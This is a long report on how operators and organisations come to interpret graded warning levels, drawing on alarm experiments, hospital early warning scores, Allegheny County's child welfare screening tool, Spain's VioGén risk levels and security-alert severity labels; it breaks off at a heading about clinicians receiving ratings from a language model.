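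Every group of students saw the same alarm, a red light with a message that the product's molecular weight was too high, but how often the alarm was right differed between groups. The students first practiced on 100 containers, with a buzzer sounding after each wrong decision. When the researchers then asked how often the system had been right, most estimates were close to the truth, so the practice had been enough to teach most students how reliable their alarm was. The researchers next told the students the exact figures and gave them 200 more containers without the buzzer. In the last 100, students whose alarms were right 10% of the time acted on about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time acted on almost all.

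Operators in most workplaces learn more slowly than this. A nurse may see only a few amber patients a week and never hear what happened to some of them. With so few cases, luck also affects what a nurse concludes. In the earlier example with 10,000 cases, about 11% of amber cases were events. At that rate, a nurse who has answered ten amber warnings has a 31% chance of having seen no events (0.89 to the tenth power), while a colleague may have seen two or three. The two could reach opposite views of amber even though the level is equally accurate for both.

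People who respond less to an alarm that is usually false have correctly learned that it is unreliable. This is called the "cry wolf" effect, a name that suggests a mistake because the wolf in the fable finally comes. Whether people are wrong to ignore the alarm depends on how bad it is to ignore a true alarm compared with responding to a false one.

### Probability matching

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. For example, a student who does this would answer about three in four alarms when 75% are true and about one in four when 25% are. The rest followed an all-or-nothing rule.

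People who cannot tell true alarms from false ones do better by acting on all of them or none than by matching. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two. Suppose 100 alarms go off and 70 are true. A student who acts on all of them is right 70 times and wrong 30 times, and earns 80 points. A student who matches acts on 70 alarms, more or less at random, of which 49 are true, and ignores 30, of which 9 are false. That student makes 58 correct decisions and 42 wrong ones, and earns 32 points.

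When the two errors have different costs, the best policy is to act on every alarm at a level if

p × cost of a missed event > (1 − p) × cost of a needless response

where p is the share of alarms at that level that are true. Otherwise it is best to ignore them all. The students' two errors cost the same, so their cut-off was 50%. On a ward, a missed event is usually much worse than a wasted check. If it is 20 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1 in 21, or just under 5%, and amber in the earlier example is well above that.

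| Response to 550 amber cases, 60 of them events | Wasted checks | Missed events | Total cost, in wasted checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all | 490 | 0 | 490 |
| Check none | 0 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Match: check a random 11% | about 53 | about 53 | about 1,120 |

Nurses who matched their responses to the track record of amber warnings would therefore lose nearly all the benefit of that level, even if they knew the record perfectly.

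The calculation assumes that operators have only the alarm to go on. A nurse who looks at each patient and correctly recognises the false alarms will respond only to the true ones, so the nurse's response rate will also be about equal to the share of true alarms. Outside the laboratory, then, such a rate doesn't prove that operators are matching.

People may match because they look for a pattern in which alarms are true, but *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, a study of choices with money at stake rather than alarms, found that people still matched when there was no pattern to find. Many rated the all-or-nothing strategy as better once the researchers described it. Matching therefore seems to be a first intuition that people can correct if they stop to think, which a busy operator may not do.

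Group averages can also make matching look more common than it is. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, average response rates rose roughly in line with the share of true alarms up to 50%. But 35 of the 56 students acted on at least 90% of their alarms or on no more than 10%. Some of these students may have been matching, since matching also produces those rates when 10% or 90% of alarms are true. Most of the others responded more often than matching would predict. For example, students with a mixed strategy acted on 66% of alarms when half were true. If a team answers half of its amber warnings, each member may be answering about half, or half the members may be answering all of them and the rest none. In the second case, amber means different things to the two groups, and the team average doesn't describe how either group responds.

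### Alarms that show how likely the event is

A two-level alarm shows the same red light for a near-certain event and a doubtful one. A likelihood alarm has several levels, each for a different probability of the event. In a 1988 study of likelihood alarms by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, participants did a tracking task while judging whether a display of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition, and an automated monitor told them how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that these alarms can help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their workload. But the study had only four participants, and the graded alarm improved their decisions about the signal only when the tracking was difficult.

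In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) tested 30 students on simulated flight tasks with an engine alarm. The alarm went off 100 times in half an hour, but only 18 of the alarms were true, because engine problems were rare and the threshold was low. In the graded version, 84 alarms were yellow with the word "WARNING", and 16 were red with the word "DANGER". The researchers told the students that 5% of the yellow alarms and 88% of the red ones would be true.

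With the graded alarm, the students responded to fewer of the alarms (37% instead of 54%) but to more of the true ones (80% instead of 56%). Their response rate to false alarms fell by half, from 54% to 27%. Responding meant opening the engine readings, so it was more like a nurse checking on a patient than making an emergency call. The colour and the word "DANGER" may have contributed to the difference, but Bustamante and Bliss cite earlier research in which the share of alarms that were true affected responses more than how urgent an alarm seemed. *Enhancing decision making by implementing likelihood alarm technology in integrated displays* (Clark and Bustamante, 2008) reports a similar experiment with 40 students, who also made more accurate decisions with graded alarms, especially when malfunctions were rare.

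Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) used the chemical plant setting again, with 60 paid participants. In the two-level version, 43% of alarms were true, and participants acted on about 70% of all alarms. The three-level version divided the same alarms into red ones, of which 88% were true, and amber ones, of which 29% were true. Participants acted on 99% of the red alarms but only 31% of the amber ones. The cry-wolf effect had moved to the amber alarms, where an ignored alarm was more likely to be false. The effect still did some harm, because about 15 of the 29 faults that set off an alarm set off an amber one. Participants who acted on three in ten amber alarms at random would have missed about ten of those 15 faults.

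Those figures come from the half of the participants who had only the alarm to guide them. The other half could open a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. With the two-level alarm, they checked 92% of alarms and acted directly on 1%. They treated amber in exactly the same way, but acted directly on 63% of red alarms and checked the other 37%. So people usually checked amber alarms when they could and mostly did nothing when they couldn't, although amber was right equally often in both cases. A hospital that leaves nurses unable to check, for example by moving them to a remote monitoring room, could change how they treat amber without changing the model or the manual.

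Not every experiment has favoured graded alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task while a system warned them of approaching aircraft. Adding a third level, an amber "maybe" between silence and red, had no overall benefit. In the first experiment, which had 12 pilots, it sped up responses when the tracking was easy and slowed them when it was hard. One likely reason the results differ from those of the other studies is that the pilots could see the traffic on the display and judge the danger for themselves, so the extra level added little.

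### Do people use every level?

If three levels are better than two, four might be better still. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) compared systems with two, three and four levels in the chemical plant with 44 students. For every 100 containers, 30 were faulty and each system gave 68 alerts. The students again practised with feedback and were then told how often each level was right.

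| System | Level | Message: the molecular weight is ... | Share true | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | too high | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three levels | Red | too high | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | potentially too high | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four levels | Red | too high | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | probably too high | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | potentially too high | 18% | 1 of 34 |

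Students were influenced more by how often an alert had been right than by its message. Those who read that the weight was "too high" acted every time when red was usually right, but only a little more than half the time when it was usually wrong. Students acted on about one in four "potentially too high" alerts in the three-level system and almost none in the four-level one, where yellow was right less often. The students with four levels made the fewest wrong decisions, mainly because they reworked fewer good containers. They did not miss significantly fewer faults.

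Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that participants had acted on most red and amber alerts and treated yellow almost like green. The participants may have reduced the four levels to two, in which case a two-level alarm with a higher threshold should work just as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey tested this with 60 students in *Do We Really Need More Stages?* by adding such an alarm. It showed red wherever the four-level system would show red or amber, and green everywhere else. As a result, 69% of its alarms were true.

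Of the 14 students with four levels, 10 ignored nearly all yellow warnings, and half acted on nearly all amber ones, as they did on red. But the stricter two-level alarm gave the best results. Everyone who used it acted on red and did not act on green. They missed fewer faults than any other group, even though the alarm was designed to miss more. The four-level system still did better than the ordinary two-level one at separating good containers from faulty ones, but this time its advantage over the three-level system was not statistically significant.

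The scoring in the experiment may explain why students merged yellow with green and amber with red. Students lost two points for a wrong decision, whether they had acted or not, so the best policy was to act on any level that was right more than half the time. Red was far above that cut-off, yellow was far below it, and amber was exactly on it. Students who merged the levels this way were therefore following a nearly perfect strategy, and may have understood all four levels very well.

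The task also allowed only two actions, repairing the container or not, so participants had to sort the four levels into two groups. The experiments therefore show that people respond to different levels with the same action, but not that the levels come to mean the same to them. On a ward, amber might have its own action, such as a repeat measurement within the hour. If nurses then treated amber exactly like green, they would be leaving out a specified step, which would be much better evidence that they had reinterpreted the level. None of these experiments gave the middle level its own action throughout, although participants who could check containers came close to having one, and they did treat amber differently from both red and green.

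### What operators do not get to see

Operators learn most about the warnings they follow up. Wiczorek and Manzey asked participants how much they trusted their alarm system before and after the main run. Among those who could check containers, trust in the two-level alarm rose slightly, while trust in the three-level one fell. The researchers suggest that people with three levels mostly checked amber alarms, which were usually false, and acted on most red ones without checking them. If so, much of their evidence about the system came from its weaker alarms.

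The same problem can make a low opinion of a level permanent. If analysts stop opening yellow alerts because few of them mattered, they will not notice when an update makes yellow alerts more accurate. They would be more likely to notice if red alerts became less accurate, because they still open those.

Feedback does not correct every misjudgement of an aid. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, asked 80 students to sort good products from faulty ones by the length of bars in a picture. Half had an aid that was right 90% of the time, and the other half had one that was right 70% of the time. The researchers set the difficulty so that an unaided student would score between the two. Students with the good aid relied on it too little, and feedback after each decision led them to rely on it more. Students with the poor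 aid should have ignored it, but they used it even when they received feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate who should share in the decision.

### Medication alerts over 18 months

The laboratory experiments lasted a few hours at most. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) covers 18 months and 993 doctors at a large hospital in Seoul. The hospital had introduced a new records system that warned doctors about problems with their prescriptions, such as a wrong dose or a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. The warnings came from a commercial database of rules, not from AI. They appeared under the prescription in red for high seriousness, orange for medium and blue for low, and doctors could carry on without responding. The researchers counted a warning as overridden if the doctor did not change the part of the prescription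 it concerned.

Doctors overrode 61.9% of the 2.7 million alerts, and overrides became more common after about month 12. On average, a doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. At least three-quarters of the doctors overrode more often than before, with the middle half showing increases between 1.5 and 9.3 points. Staff turnover cannot explain the increase, since the study included only doctors who had prescribed in every month.

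The increase was about three points larger among doctors who received the most alerts than among those who received the fewest, after adjustment for specialty, seniority and the variety of drugs they prescribed. That fits the idea that experience with alerts leads people to ignore them. But the doctors who received the most alerts may also be the busiest and skip alerts for lack of time.

Cha and colleagues break down the increase in overrides by place, seniority and type of alert, but not by colour, so the study cannot show whether red came to mean something less serious. If the whole increase came from blue alerts, the doctors may have learned to separate trivial warnings from serious ones, as the students did with yellow. It would be much more worrying if overrides of red alerts rose as much as those of blue. The researchers also did not assess whether each override was appropriate.

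The alerts may also have changed. Both the number of alerts and the override rate rose after the first year, and the supplier updated the database every month. Cha and colleagues know of no major change to the rules, but they can't exclude one. If the extra alerts were less useful, doctors with the same standards as before would have overridden a larger share. The override rate alone therefore can't show whether the doctors or the alerts changed.

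### When real events become rare

Experience also affects how operators judge cases. A nurse who answers an amber warning must decide whether the patient is deteriorating, and will remember the warning as true or false accordingly. If the nurse's idea of "deteriorating" shifts, amber's track record will appear to change even if the patients and the model stay the same. Psychologists have found that rarity can shift such judgements in opposite directions.

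People can widen a category when examples of it become rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people dots that ranged from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. They also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and innocuous requests as unethical when unethical requests became rare. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about the effect or paid them to resist it.

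Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, found a similar but small effect when 138 students, none of them studying medicine or psychology, judged whether short descriptions of behaviour were signs of mental illness. For about half of the students, the share of clear cases fell from 33% to 4%, and these students became somewhat more likely to count other descriptions as illness. The researchers calculated only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of this size, so the study needs repeating.

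The opposite result is older and more consistent. When targets are rare, people searching for them become less willing to report one and miss a larger share. Researchers have found this low-prevalence effect in airport baggage screeners and radiologists as well as in students. On a ward where emergencies become rare, the first effect would lead nurses to count more amber warnings as justified, while the low-prevalence effect would lead them to count fewer.

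Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) compared the two effects and found that the direction depends on whether people get feedback after each decision. One explanation is that people try to balance their two kinds of error. When blue dots become rare, most of the errors that feedback reveals are purple dots called blue, so people say "blue" less often. Without feedback, they don't find out that blue has become rare, and may suspect that they are saying "blue" too rarely.

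*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) tested whether this applies to professionals. Blast cells are abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The researchers showed images of single cells to 25 novices and 21 professionals, most of them laboratory technologists, and asked whether each was a blast. Everyone judged 360 images with feedback and 360 without. In each set, half of the first 120 images came from the blast categories, then the share dropped to 20% without announcement.

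With feedback, both groups grew more reluctant to report a blast once blasts became rare, though the professionals shifted less. Professionals who examined more than 1,000 blood smears a year also shifted significantly. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. There was no clear sign of the widening of categories that Levari and colleagues found with dots, perhaps because a blast cell has a firmer definition than "blue".

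Some participants had the set with feedback first. In the next set, half of the images were blasts again, but with no feedback to show this, these participants remained reluctant to report blasts and did not adjust over the 120 images. A novice of average ability who had feedback first would report about 31% of the blasts, compared with about 64% for novices who had not yet had feedback. Professionals were reluctant from the start even without earlier feedback, possibly because blasts are rare in their daily work.

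Such caution can come from instructions as well as feedback. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which telling people that blasts would be rare made both novices and experts less willing to report them. A manual that describes an event as very rare might have the same effect on the nurses who read it.

None of these studies involved a graded warning, so it is uncertain how strongly rarity affects judgements prompted by one. But the blood-cell results suggest a risk for staff who move between sites. A nurse who has worked on a quiet ward and quickly learned of each false alarm may have become slow to accept that a patient with an amber warning is deteriorating. After moving to a ward where deterioration is common, the nurse could go on dismissing amber warnings even though they are now right much more often, especially if the nurse learns of missed cases late or not at all.

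## How do teams and organisations give a level a meaning of their own?

The students in the alarm experiments learned about each level from their own cases. A nurse who joins a ward also sees which scores the experienced nurses take seriously, and may adopt their interpretation before answering any warnings. A team can therefore keep its own meaning for a level even as its members change. The best evidence comes from hospitals, with thinner evidence from child welfare, policing and security operations. Few of these systems are AI in the modern sense. The hospital scores add up points for vital signs, and Spain's police tool applies a fixed formula to a questionnaire. The American child welfare tool is a statistical model built on administrative records.

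### A warning score that nurses treat as normal

Hospitals in the Copenhagen region score each patient's vital signs from 0 to 20, using a modified version of Britain's National Early Warning Score. A protocol sets out what staff must do at each score. *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* (Petersen, Rasmussen and Rydahl-Hansen, 2017) reports on five group discussions with 18 nurses from a medical and a surgical ward, about two years after their hospital introduced the score. The moderator asked whether they told a doctor about a score of 3, as the protocol requires. One nurse said no, another said never, and a third said only on arrival.

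| Score | What the protocol requires | What nurses on the medical ward described |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | The on-call doctor hears about the patient and assesses them | Normal; nurses manage the patient themselves |
| 6 | The on-call doctor assesses the patient urgently | Normal; nurses manage the patient themselves |
| 7–8 | A doctor comes within 30 minutes; staff consider calling the emergency team | High risk; nurses begin to consult the doctor, but rarely ask for an immediate visit |
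| 9 or more | A doctor comes within 15 minutes; a senior doctor or the emergency team must evaluate the patient | Nurses consult the doctor; the emergency team is a last resort |

Nurses did not call a doctor about every patient who scored between 3 and 6, partly because there were so many that finding the time seemed unrealistic. But they also regarded these patients as low risk and felt able to treat them without help. One expected that a doctor would only ask for another measurement in an hour. By treating the level as low risk, the nurses had given it a different meaning from the protocol's.

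The meaning also depended on the ward. Nurses on the medical ward generally considered patients high risk from a score of 7, and those on the surgical ward from around 4. Petersen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the medical ward's larger share of elderly, frail patients. A patient with a score of 5 would therefore be high risk on the surgical ward and normal on the medical ward. Surgical nurses said they try to move patients who turn out to have no surgical problem to the medical ward, so a patient could go from high risk to normal without any change in condition.

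Experienced nurses said they had their own triggers for calling a doctor, based on what they had seen over the years. Younger nurses seemed to have adopted this approach with much less experience. This is the most direct account in these hospital studies of newcomers learning from colleagues how to interpret a score, but it relies on what nurses said in discussions, and the head nurses chose the participants. Nobody recorded how staff interpreted a 3 when the score was new. The medical ward may have treated it as normal from the first week, in which case its meaning never drifted.

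The nurses may also have exaggerated. In an earlier review of 144 serious adverse events at the same hospital, staff had escalated care appropriately for 60% of patients who scored 3 or more, so they often did respond to such scores. These patients went on to have a cardiac arrest or another emergency, so they may have looked sicker than most patients with a 3. Even so, staff had escalated care appropriately for only 41% of those who scored 6 or more, and had followed the whole protocol in 12 of the 144 cases.

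### Junior nurses, senior nurses and doctors

People on the same ward can also use a score in different ways. *Critical Points of Risk in Registered Nurses' Use of the NEWS* (Nadaf, Bench and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 16 nurses at a London hospital. Junior nurses tended to follow the protocol. One was afraid of getting into trouble otherwise, because the outreach team, critical-care specialists who support the wards, might tell the nurse's manager. Senior nurses were more flexible. Some had called off the outreach team because they knew why the patient's score was high and had already started treatment. One asked what the team could do that the ward's own nurses couldn't.

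These senior nurses agreed that a high score meant the patient was at risk, but they replaced the requested action with one of their own. Some junior nurses carried out the requested action without forming a view of the risk. Doctors may use the score to rank patients. *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems* (Langkjaer, Bove and colleagues, 2021) reports on focus groups with 45 Danish nurses, who said that doctors see the patients with the highest scores first. A doctor who uses the score this way needs to know only that an 8 is higher than a 5, not what a 5 means by itself.

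*Optimising paediatric afferent component early warning systems* (Jacob, Moriarty and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies of children's and adult wards and reports the same split by experience. Junior staff used scores to detect deterioration, while experienced staff used them to confirm what they already suspected. In one study, doctors saw the score as a nursing tool and did not value it, so nurses who relied on it had difficulty getting a doctor to come.

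Doctors seem to react quite differently to high scores. In *Developing a sociocultural framework of compliance*, one nurse said that a score of 5 gave nurses the confidence to insist on an immediate review. Another said that doctors commonly react to such calls by asking the nurse to stop calling, particularly at night. These nurses may have worked with different doctors, but their accounts suggest that a nurse can't count on a 5 having the same effect on every doctor.

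Doctors sometimes take a low score as proof that a patient is well. A nurse in *Experiences of current vital signs monitoring practices and views of wearable monitoring* described worrying about a patient and being told he was fine because his score was zero. Nurses in London and Denmark described similar cases. A zero means only that the vital signs are within their normal ranges, and the nurses were often worried about something the score leaves out, such as the patient's colour or a change in behaviour.

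Hospital policy can encourage staff to treat a graded score as a two-level alarm. A senior nurse in London pointed out that a patient's score can rise from zero to 2 and then to 3 without anyone reporting it, because the hospital's policy is to escalate at 5. If staff ignore everything below 5, they reduce a score with about twenty steps to two levels.

Staff in different specialties also adapt the score to their patients. For *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score* (2022), Langkjaer, Bundgaard and colleagues spent 180 hours observing 32 nurses on 15 Danish wards. Nurses on a blood-disease ward paid particular attention to points for fever, because infections are especially dangerous for their patients. On a neurology ward where several patients had high scores, a nurse said the staff were used to acute conditions and not nervous about them.

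Some nurses interpret a score relative to the individual patient. *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting* reports that observers heard staff justify doing nothing by saying the readings were usual for that patient. Staff also did not always call again if a patient's readings stayed equally abnormal. These nurses seem to have taken a warning to mean that the patient had got worse, whereas under the protocol, staff should respond to the score itself. Their interpretation is sensible for someone with a chronic lung disease whose oxygen level is always low, but much riskier for a patient who has been seriously ill since yesterday and has not improved.

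### A long-term prediction for an immediate decision

*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) describes how call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, handle hotline reports of child abuse and neglect. They question the caller, look up the family's records and consider a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The screening staff then decide whether to investigate, and the county strongly encourages an investigation for the highest scores.

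The score estimates how likely the child is to enter foster care within two years. According to *AI Mismatches* (2025), the county uses this as a stand-in for long-term maltreatment, while the workers focus on whether the child is safe now. The two can easily differ. A minor complaint about a family with a long history of contact with the authorities might get a high score, even if the child is in no immediate danger. The score might be low for a first report of a serious injury if the family has few records.

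If a screener decides not to investigate the minor complaint, the county's data will show a disagreement with the tool. But the screener may accept that the child is likely to enter foster care at some point and still think that this complaint does not call for a visit. It is more dangerous for a screener to take a low score to mean that the child is safe tonight, which the model never estimated.

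The tool's stated purpose does not make this distinction very clear. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that the score is meant to help when the call gives an incomplete picture of "the immediate or long-arc risk of the children", so a screener could reasonably conclude that the score covers both.

Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed workers who used the tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises their findings: screeners had been told little about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly, and made learning about it into a game they played together. Kawakami and colleagues also found that workers knew their own aims differed from what the model predicted.

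The game shows how a group can come to share an unwritten understanding of what a score means. When colleagues discuss why one family scored higher than another, they develop theories about what drives the score, and new screeners can pick up those theories as they learn the job. Some of the theories may be correct. But if screeners see only the scores and not which children later enter foster care, they can learn to predict the tool's scores without learning how often the tool is right.

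### VioGén and the lowest level of risk

Spanish police use VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who has reported abuse by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer answers 35 questions, and the system assigns a level that determines how much protection the woman gets. The system uses no machine learning, and its cut-offs stay fixed while it runs. Before 2025 it had five levels, which Spain's equality ministry lists as "no apreciado", low, medium, high and extreme. "No apreciado", the lowest, means roughly that the assessment found no risk, and English-language reports usually translate it as "negligible".

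Officials told the New York Times, in a 2024 investigation republished by The Star, that officers accept the system's rating about 95% of the time. Officers may be deferring to the system, but they may also have reached the same conclusion independently or had no time to look further. The current rules also let officers raise a level but not lower it, so an officer who thinks a rating is too high is still recorded as accepting it.

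Some evidence suggests that people took the lowest levels to mean that a woman was safe. In 2016, a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2022, relatives of Lobna Hemid asked her lawyer for help because her husband was ignoring a restraining order, and were told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Her husband later killed her. The newspaper picked these cases because they ended in a killing, so they can't show how most officers and judges understood the levels.

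Women at the lowest levels were still at risk, however. According to interior ministry figures in the same investigation, about 8% of those rated negligible and 14% of those rated low reported being harmed again. "Negligible" was the wrong word for a risk of 8%, but the women with that rating did face a lower risk than the others, and both rates were below the roughly 15% that the government gives for all cases.

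The newspaper also found that 55 of the 98 women whose killings a judicial body had reviewed were rated at one of the two lowest levels. Most women are rated at those levels, so this count doesn't show that the ratings failed completely. At the time of the report, 83% of active cases were classified as involving little risk. If the share was similar in earlier years, a woman at the lower levels was about a quarter as likely to be killed as a woman at the higher ones. The true difference in danger may have been larger, because women at the higher levels also received more protection.

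#### Why Spain removed the level

The new protocol, Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), abolished the level "no apreciado" (no risk found) from the end of June 2025. The change is meant to match the levels more closely to the risk that the system detects. It is also meant to remove an apparent mismatch between the label and what happened afterwards, since some women assessed at this level suffered attacks that could be serious.

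According to the protocol, the old level stood for the risk in the general population. An officer who took it to mean that a woman was in no special danger had therefore correctly understood a definition that was itself wrong, and more training in what the levels meant would only have reinforced the error. The new "low" stands for the risk faced by the average woman who has reported abuse, with some additional risk factors taken into account.

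*En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (Baena, 2026) reports that by August 2026, 89,016 of 106,549 active cases were classified as low risk, 16,355 as medium, 1,157 as high and 21 as extreme. About 84% of the women are at the bottom of the scale, almost the same share as were previously classified as facing little risk. "Low" is a better label than "no apreciado", but it is now the lowest level. The avalanche research suggests that people judge a level partly by its position, so officers could come to treat "low" as they treated "no apreciado".

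The new level probably also combines women whose risks differ. If women who would once have been rated "no apreciado" are now rated "low", the label covers groups with reported rates of 8% and 14%. The protocol divides "low" in two, but according to whether a court has ordered protective measures. Police must reassess a woman within 60 days if these measures are in force and within 90 days if not.

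### Severity labels in security operations

Analysts in security operations centres sort through alerts about possible attacks, usually labelled by severity, such as low, medium, high or critical. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a survey and interview study of people who do this work, found that many alarms were technically correct but had a harmless explanation within the organisation. For example, a high-severity alert might appear every Sunday night because an administrator copies a large number of files. An analyst who closes it without investigating is using local knowledge. A new colleague who has seen only the closing may learn that high-severity alerts of this type don't matter, and miss one caused by somebody else copying the files.

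Managers may not share the analysts' view of such alerts. Kokulu and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 analysts and managers for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*. They found disagreements between the two groups and considered these a risk to the centres' effectiveness. Neither study was designed to measure what people think each severity label means. A manager who reports the number of high-severity alerts to the board might plausibly think of them as near misses while the analysts think of them as routine, but these interviews don't establish that.

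### How a local meaning takes hold

Understaffing is the most obvious cause. A police commander in Seville told the New York Times that about 20 new cases of gender violence arrive every day, and a police union said that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. When a level contains more cases than the staff can handle, they have to leave some out. At first they may know that they are doing less than they should. If nothing terrible happens, "we can't respond to every 3" can turn into "a 3 doesn't need a response", and a newcomer may hear only the second version.

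The Spanish protocol has a rule that could slow this process. When an officer can't provide all the measures a level requires, the officer must notify whoever can assign more resources and record the problem in the system, so the shortage is documented. When a Danish nurse doesn't call a doctor about a 3, there is no such record of why.

Fear of blame can push people towards the official meaning or away from it. Junior nurses in London followed the score partly to avoid a reprimand, and a Danish nurse in the focus groups spoke of documenting "to cover our backs". For nurses like these, a low score can come to mean that nobody will blame them for waiting. The Danish nurses in Petersen's study had a reason not to follow very high scores, because they had found the emergency team intimidating. Some had felt stupid after calling it, so they waited until they had no alternative.

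Staff also pass on scores without the details behind them. A surgical nurse in the Danish focus groups valued the score as a shared language for nurses and doctors, since it is quick to say that a patient has gone from 3 to 8 in six hours. But the person who receives the number has to interpret it, and may work on a ward where 5 is normal. Staff can also hand over responsibility along with the score. One London nurse admitted that a patient with a 5 or 6 becomes "someone else's problem" once escalated. If the senior nurse then decides to manage the patient alone, the junior nurse may wrongly believe that a specialist is involved.

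Targets and routines can alter the score itself. In London, nurses complained that colleagues wrote down breathing rates without counting them. One described a patient who was visibly short of breath but whose rate was recorded as 20 breaths a minute, which adds nothing to the score. Where this is common, a low score may mean only that nobody measured the patient properly. Healthcare assistants also measured up to ten patients in a row before reporting any results, so a high score could be an hour old by the time a nurse heard about it.

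#### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation can come to accept a warning sign. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets that the design did not allow for. But each time the shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers had another reason to classify the damage as an acceptable risk, and they came to expect it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the people involved were mostly not breaking rules knowingly, because they were behaving properly by the standards their own group had developed.

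The Danish nurses' view of scores from 3 to 6 looks similar. They thought their approach was reasonable and did not endanger patients, and most patients with these scores do recover. The comparison is limited, though, because Vaughan could follow the engineers' decisions over several years in official documents, whereas the hospital studies describe wards at one point in time. The studies show the result her theory would predict, but not the gradual steps towards it.

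#### Practical drift

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, described a related process he called practical drift, in which local practice slowly separates from written procedure. He argued that it contributed to a 1994 accident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Each unit had adapted the rules to suit its own work. This caused no trouble while the units operated separately, but each assumed the others were still following the written rules, and on the day of the accident their actions did not fit together.

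For graded warnings, this suggests that a local meaning is most dangerous when a case passes between groups. A medical ward can function for years with 7 as its threshold if everyone there knows. Problems arise when a surgical nurse sends over a patient with a score of 5 and assumes the medical nurses will be alarmed, or when a hospital manager plans the number of on-call doctors as if nurses called about every score of 3. Vaughan's theory better explains why one group stops worrying about a level, while Snook's better explains why other groups don't notice.

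### Are local readings mistakes?

Departing from the specification can be the right decision. The Allegheny tool allowed an unusual test of this because a technical fault caused it to show some screeners miscalculated scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores shown with the ones the model should have produced. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. If they had strictly complied with the score, they would have acted on more of the errors.

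The screeners could do this because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, which gave them a chance to notice a score that did not fit. The result doesn't show that they understood the score better than its designers did. The study also defines a "wrong" score as one that differs from the model's intended output, which can itself be wrong about a child. Still, the screeners' experience is a reason not to force staff to accept every rating. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* describes another study of the tool, in which decisions based on the score alone would have been racially biased, and workers reduced the bias by overriding the score.

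Nurses also know things that a score can't show. In the Danish system, any breathing rate above 24 gets the maximum of three points. Petersen and colleagues give the example of a patient whose rate rises from 25 to 44 breaths a minute. The score stays the same, but nurses said they would check such a patient more often. The protocol sets only a minimum number of checks, so the extra checks don't contradict it.

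A Danish trial also tested a version of the score that nurses could adjust using their own judgement. They could lower a patient's score by up to 4 points or raise it by up to 6, under rules set by each ward's management. The trial, which Langkjaer and colleagues summarise in their observational study, randomly assigned hospitals to the adjustable or the standard score and included 90,964 patients. Overall, about as many patients died within 30 days with the adjustable score as with the standard one, and nurses took slightly fewer routine measurements. Deaths were higher among surgical patients with the adjustable score, but a result for one subgroup could be due to chance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall finding. The trial does not support the view that nurses' judgement generally makes the score worse, or much better.

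The nurses were partly right to treat scores from 3 to 6 as normal. Petersen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 0.41% of patients with these scores, about one in 240, died within 48 hours of admission. But nearly a third of all patients had such scores, and they accounted for almost 40% of the deaths in that period. A ward that never tells a doctor about these patients leaves out many of those who will die early.

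The nurses would have had trouble discovering this from their own work. At a rate of 0.41%, a nurse who has cared for 200 of these patients has a 44% chance of never having seen one die within two days. Colleagues with the same experience would agree, in good faith, that a 3 is nothing to worry about.

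## What happened when clinicians received red, yellow and green from a language model?

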